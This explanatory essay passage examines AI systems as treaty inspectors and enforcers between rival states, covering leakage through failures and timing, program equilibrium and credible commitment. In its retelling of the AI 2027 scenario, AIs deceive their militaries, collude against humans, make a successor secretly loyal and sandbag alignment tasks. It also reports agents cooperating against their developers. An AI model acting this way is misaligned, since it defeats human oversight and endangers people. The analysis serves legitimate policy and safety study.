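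*Auditor in a box* includes an appeal process. A government that the inspector has wrongly accused could correct an error in its data or propose another question whose answer would clear it, and the inspector would examine this inside the sealed hardware. A public log would record each side's failed appeals, to expose a cheater that kept trying different excuses. Cankaya also wants governments to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from a violation. He cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction to show what can happen when governments act on ambiguous evidence.

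### When the verdict reveals too much

Short answers limit what an inspector can give away. One yes-or-no answer a week comes to 52 bits of information a year, far too little to steal a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights take up trillions of bits. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million, such as the location of a secret base. Both governments therefore have to approve every question beforehand, and each will want to keep the list short.

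A rival could also tamper with its computer so that failures leak information. For example, the computer might give a wrong answer whenever it finds a certain word in the secret files. The three answers would no longer match, so no answer would leave the room, but the rival would learn from the failure that the word was there. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on failures, above which the governments would investigate. The timing of an answer could also carry a message, so the inspected state would pass each answer on at a fixed or random time. He thinks a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter, but the room might hold only three racks of servers, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

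Cryptography could eventually make the room unnecessary. According to Lawfare, one government could run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to the other that the result was correct without revealing the data. The rival's equipment would then never touch the secrets. But these proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one advanced chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages of text. At that speed, governments could prove a few hundred sampled calculations, but an AI inspector could not read a laboratory's entire code and records this way.

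## AI as a guarantor of agreements

Inspectors can detect that a state has broken a treaty but cannot force it to comply. In the ten-period example, A attacked because B would have no reason to keep its promise once B was strong. A would have attacked even with perfect inspectors, because B could have broken the promise openly. A guarantor would be an AI that enforced B's promise whether or not B still wanted to keep it.

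With such a guarantee, A would get its 0.6 in every period, for a total of 6 instead of 5, and B would get 4 instead of 3. The combined gain of 2 equals the total loss from the war that the guarantee prevents.

### Handing force to an AI

*Freeing Thucydides* makes the boldest case for AI as a guarantor. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one because it cannot trust the rising power's promises. The author credits Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research with the idea that AI could end such traps and calls the essay speculative.

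No higher authority enforces promises between great powers the way a state enforces contracts between its citizens. The essay suggests that an AI in control of weapons could do this, because it might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a particular set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

The proposal works only if AIs can construct the deal and people trust the AIs. The essay lists several ways the AIs of rival states could construct it. They could jointly train a successor to enforce the terms, or inspect each other's weights. They could also keep a model's weights in joint custody, for example by encrypting them with a key split between the two governments, so that neither could run or retrain the model alone.

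Conflicting goals would not usually prevent a deal. Two states that wanted the same indivisible thing could draw lots for it, for example, and a guarantor could make the loser accept the result. The exception is a state that values its rival's losses for their own sake, because it would not consider the rival's suffering in a war a waste.

As for trust, the essay predicts that armed forces and economies will become increasingly automated. If a leader already relied on AIs to run critical functions, those same AIs would explain why a deal was better than fighting. Governments could also start with small agreements and extend them.

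### Promises written as programs

Game theorists have studied a simple kind of automatic guarantee. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Suppose states A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma over testing, with the same payoffs as before. Instead of choosing directly, each submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses. Two of the programs they could submit are:

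- CliqueBot: if the other program is identical to this one, test. Otherwise, skip the tests.
- AlwaysSkip: skip the tests.

| A's program | B submits CliqueBot | B submits AlwaysSkip |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| AlwaysSkip | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both submit CliqueBot, both test and get 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program detects the difference and skips, so B gets at most 2, which is what it would get with AlwaysSkip. Neither state can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each has made a conditional promise that it cannot break, without needing an authority to punish violations.

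CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in B's copy would make both programs skip. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

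Two DupocBots also cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. If a short enough proof existed that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, uses this fact to show that such a proof does exist.

### Why a neural network is not readable in this way

Two governments could easily check that they hold identical copies of a model by comparing the files. But they could not read what the model will do from its billions of numbers, as they could from CliqueBot's text. Identical copies could behave differently once the governments gave them different orders and information.

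To use a model as DupocBot uses a program, a government would have to prove how the model would behave in a crisis. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* illustrates the difficulty with the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all the connections between its 302 neurons, but after years of work they still mostly cannot explain its behaviour from the map. Even a perfect reading of an AI's weights could miss a plan that relied on something the AI had hidden elsewhere before the inspection, such as a program on another computer.

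*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023) reports that no one is known to have trained neural networks to cooperate by reading each other in full. It proposes instead giving each AI a trustworthy measure, perhaps from a mediator, of how similarly the other makes the decision. Partial information seems to help. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only a rough idea of which program they were facing, greater transparency made more cooperation possible, and cooperation spread more in a simulated population.

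Another option is for a neural network to write a short program that makes the decision. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for games of this kind. Some of their strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. People could read such a program only if it were simple, and many terms of an AI treaty are hard to reduce to code. The rival would also need to know that the program controlled the data centre or the missile.

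### Other ways to make a promise believable

Leskelä, writing for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, looked for ways advanced AIs could make credible commitments to each other. Each of them has serious drawbacks.

| Mechanism | Why others would believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can read how the AI decides | Current AIs are opaque, and a more capable one may hide its intentions |
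| Central arbitrator | A far more capable AI, built jointly, judges whether each party means what it says | It needs vast computing power |
| Network of trust | Somebody they already trust vouches for the AI | It depends on links that may not exist |
| Automatic device | A simple machine carries out the promise | It is inflexible and can misfire |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for its principal | Others still have to verify the agent's incentives |
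| Reputation and punishment | Breaking the promise would be costly later | It fails when one betrayal could win everything |

*Freeing Thucydides* in effect proposes a central arbitrator with weapons. Leskelä mostly considers an arbitrator that only verifies intentions, because AIs might accept it more readily than one that punishes them. Verification may be enough for an AI whose aims do not change, but governments' aims do. Even if the arbitrator truthfully reported country B's good intentions today, its report would not bind B's next president.

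Leskelä also suggests that promises may be easier to make credible than threats. An AI that wants others to verify its intentions needs their help, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Automatic devices are an exception. The Soviet Union apparently built a system to launch nuclear retaliation with little human involvement, but told outsiders little about it, which made it a poor deterrent.

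*Treaty-Following AI* offers a milder guarantee through delegation. Each state would keep its own agents, which would refuse only orders that breached the treaty. The article argues that ordinary agents would make treaties harder to keep. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders whenever this helped the government. The rival could not tell such a breach from one the government had ordered, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. *Law-Following AI 3* similarly expects states to be very reluctant to sign agreements with a party that cannot show its agents will comply.

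The article also cites research in which machines complied much more often than people when asked to cheat on someone's behalf. Human officials sometimes refuse, resign or leak. A treaty-following agent would restore some of that resistance, but only if the treaty covered all the relevant agents. If it covered only military agents, a government could give the forbidden task to a civilian one.

### A treaty that AIs write for themselves

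*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, contains a treaty much like the one in *Freeing Thucydides*. In the ending where the race continues, an American company asks its AI, Agent-4, to design an obedient successor. Agent-4 has aims of its own and secretly makes the successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, which is also unaligned, realises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against people.

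Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other country is preparing terrible weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 the AIs propose a way out: they will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both, with the goal that both America and China flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces every chip that runs Agent-5. The world celebrates, but Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the aims of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

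The story shows how all the mechanisms could work as intended and still fail people, though as fiction it is not evidence of how likely this is. The two AIs trained a joint successor, checked each other's work and kept their bargain, but people were not parties to it. AIs can therefore guarantee an agreement only if those on both sides are aligned before they negotiate. Otherwise, people would be relying on unaligned AIs to check the result.

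AIs have already cooperated in ways their developers did not want. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They therefore treat cooperation between AIs as a danger as well as a benefit. The transparency that would help two AIs keep a treaty could also help them collude against the people overseeing them.

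According to the scenario, a joint successor could work if researchers knew how to align a superintelligence, since an AI that can follow its developer's specification could also follow a treaty. Replacing the old AIs without giving either side a chance to cheat would be harder, and the scenario suggests doing it gradually. Suppose each country has 100 units of AI infrastructure and strength is proportional to infrastructure. If one country breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, its 70 loyal units face its own 30 treaty-bound units and the other country's 100. When the replacement is only 5% complete, 95 units face 105, so the treaty offers little protection at the start.

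### Whose side the AI is on

Even if both governments set out to build an honest guarantor, one of them might give it a hidden loyalty. This would be more dangerous than a hidden flaw in an inspector, which would miss a violation, because the guarantor could turn its weapons on one of the parties. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that a model's weights alone do not show how it will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly built successor, and that every method of checking would itself have to be checked.

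In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is disloyal. It does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception. But the probes are known to raise false alarms, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on such evidence, because each would suspect the other of exaggerating or dismissing it to gain an advantage.

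The essay's main reply is that the countries don't need to be certain the AI will keep its word, because the deal only has to be better than the alternative. The ten-period example shows how much trust this requires. If A hands over its weapons and the AI turns out to serve B, A gets 0.6 in the first period and nothing afterward. If A thinks the AI is honest with probability q, the deal is worth 6q + 0.6(1 − q) to A, which is more than the 5 A expects from attacking if q is above about 81%. B similarly fears that the AI serves A, but B expects only 3 from a war, so it needs to be only about 72% sure that the AI is honest.

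If each side lost 0.15 per period to war instead of 0.1, these thresholds would fall to about 72% and 58%. So governments that expected a terrible war might reasonably accept a guarantor they seriously doubted. But the reply is weaker for a state that could wait safely, as a nuclear power might if Fearon is right that AGI would not undermine its deterrent.

An AI might also be secretly loyal to a person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* discusses government AIs that would refuse to break the law. One advantage of law over morality is that it comes from a few recognised sources and has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. A law-following AI might refuse to help a president seize power illegally, but it would offer less protection against a leader who could rewrite the law first.

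### Who would build it

Neither the United States nor China is likely to hand control of its weapons to a model built by the other. Leskelä thinks that if several AIs of similar ability built an arbitrator together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. But if one side's AI were much better, it might hide a flaw that the other side's AI could not find, so the country with the weaker AI would have the most reason to refuse the arbitrator.

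The country ahead would have a different reason to hesitate. Letting its rival check how it trained the guarantor would reveal its best methods, which the rival could use to catch up. The two could avoid this by using an older model that both already understood, but that model would be less capable than the systems it had to restrain. Leskelä thinks an arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the AIs it judges and keep growing as they improved.

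A country that both sides trusted could act as a link between them, as in Leskelä's network of trust. If the United States were 90% sure of the intermediary, and the intermediary were 90% sure of the guarantor, the United States could be about 81% sure of the guarantor, assuming it gets no protection when either link fails. That is about the minimum A needs in the example.

*Freeing Thucydides* would answer that leaders need not understand the guarantor, because they can rely on their own AIs to examine it. This would be reasonable if those AIs were aligned. But an AI that can explain why a deal is good might also be able to persuade its leader to accept a bad one. A persuasive mediator poses the same danger, but the stakes here are much higher.

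### Whether it would come in time

A guarantor is most useful before power shifts. If one became available only in the second period of the ten-period example, A's chance of winning a war would already have fallen to 20%, and B would agree to give A at most 0.3 per period. A would foresee this and attack in the first period.

*Freeing Thucydides* admits that building the deals, checking them and learning to trust the AIs could all be slow, and that one side might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem. In late 2027 a frightened Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. AIs cannot yet enforce a deal at that point. By the time both governments are ready to sign one in 2029, their AIs can enforce it but are already in control.

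The essay also concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, though its author thinks higher stakes would also increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader objected that the stakes might instead make uncertainty about who will win intolerable, so that "the situation ends in fire". The reader asked why AI should be expected to improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything, and the essay does not give a reason.

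AI could speed up some of the work, such as drafting terms and searching code for flaws. Governments also have to ratify a treaty, install hardware and watch the guarantor for long enough to trust it, and these steps would be harder to speed up. Inspectors who need four months for a joint inspection can finish before their results are out of date if new models appear every six months, but not if they appear every two. A long record of good behaviour may not help much, because an AI or a state planning a betrayal would behave well while the stakes were low.

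The guarantor would have to win this race only once, because after it controlled the weapons, it could enforce limits on further development. A treaty that slowed AI development could also allow time to build a guarantor, but human governments would have to agree on that treaty and enforce it themselves.

### Who would be locked in

A settlement between great powers would reflect each one's strength when it signed. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that the parties would want it to last forever, since each would rather put its weapons beyond use than face another challenge later. The AI enforcing the settlement would not die and would have no outside rival to overthrow it, so if the leaders who signed had bad aims, it might enforce those aims indefinitely.

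People who have no power when an agreement is made could do badly under it even if nobody means them harm. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario, describes a treaty in which Consensus-1 allows one AI up to 25% of the resources in space and another up to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute. A deal between Washington and Beijing might treat other countries, and perhaps their own citizens, similarly.

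Agreeing to review the terms later would weaken the guarantee. Suppose the terms in the ten-period example reopen in the fifth period. A gets 0.6 in each of the first four periods and at most 0.3 in each of the other six, for a total of at most 4.2. Since this is less than 5, A attacks. B could try to make up for the later losses by giving A more at the start, but the basic conflict would remain. A guarantee persuades a declining state because the stronger side cannot change it, and this also makes an unjust settlement hard to change.

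Some readers of the essay see permanence as a benefit. One argues that deals between AIs would weaken the competitive pressures that push people aside when they are no longer useful, making a good future more likely. The essay also notes that a settlement need not cover everything. The parties could give up their weapons permanently and, if they valued doing so, leave culture and politics open.

### Keeping people in the decision

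A guarantor with its own weapons would also conflict with what the American and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In China's account, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

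Governments could try to combine an AI guarantee with human control by requiring a person to approve each use of force. But if country B broke the treaty and a Chinese or American officer had to approve the punishment, the officer's government could order a refusal. The guarantee would then be only as good as that government's promise, and the commitment problem would return. If the AI could act without approval, the guarantee would be stronger, but people would no longer control a major military action.

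Treaty-following agents fit the understanding better. A person would still have to order an attack, and the AI could refuse only if the attack would break the treaty. Such agents could prevent some breaches but could not punish a state that used human soldiers or unrestricted AIs instead. Governments could also give a guarantor powers short of force, such as control over the permissions that keep AI chips running, as in Plan A.

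Even these limited powers may meet political resistance. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Anyone who agrees with him has reason to distrust an AI guarantor, even if both governments sign the treaty.
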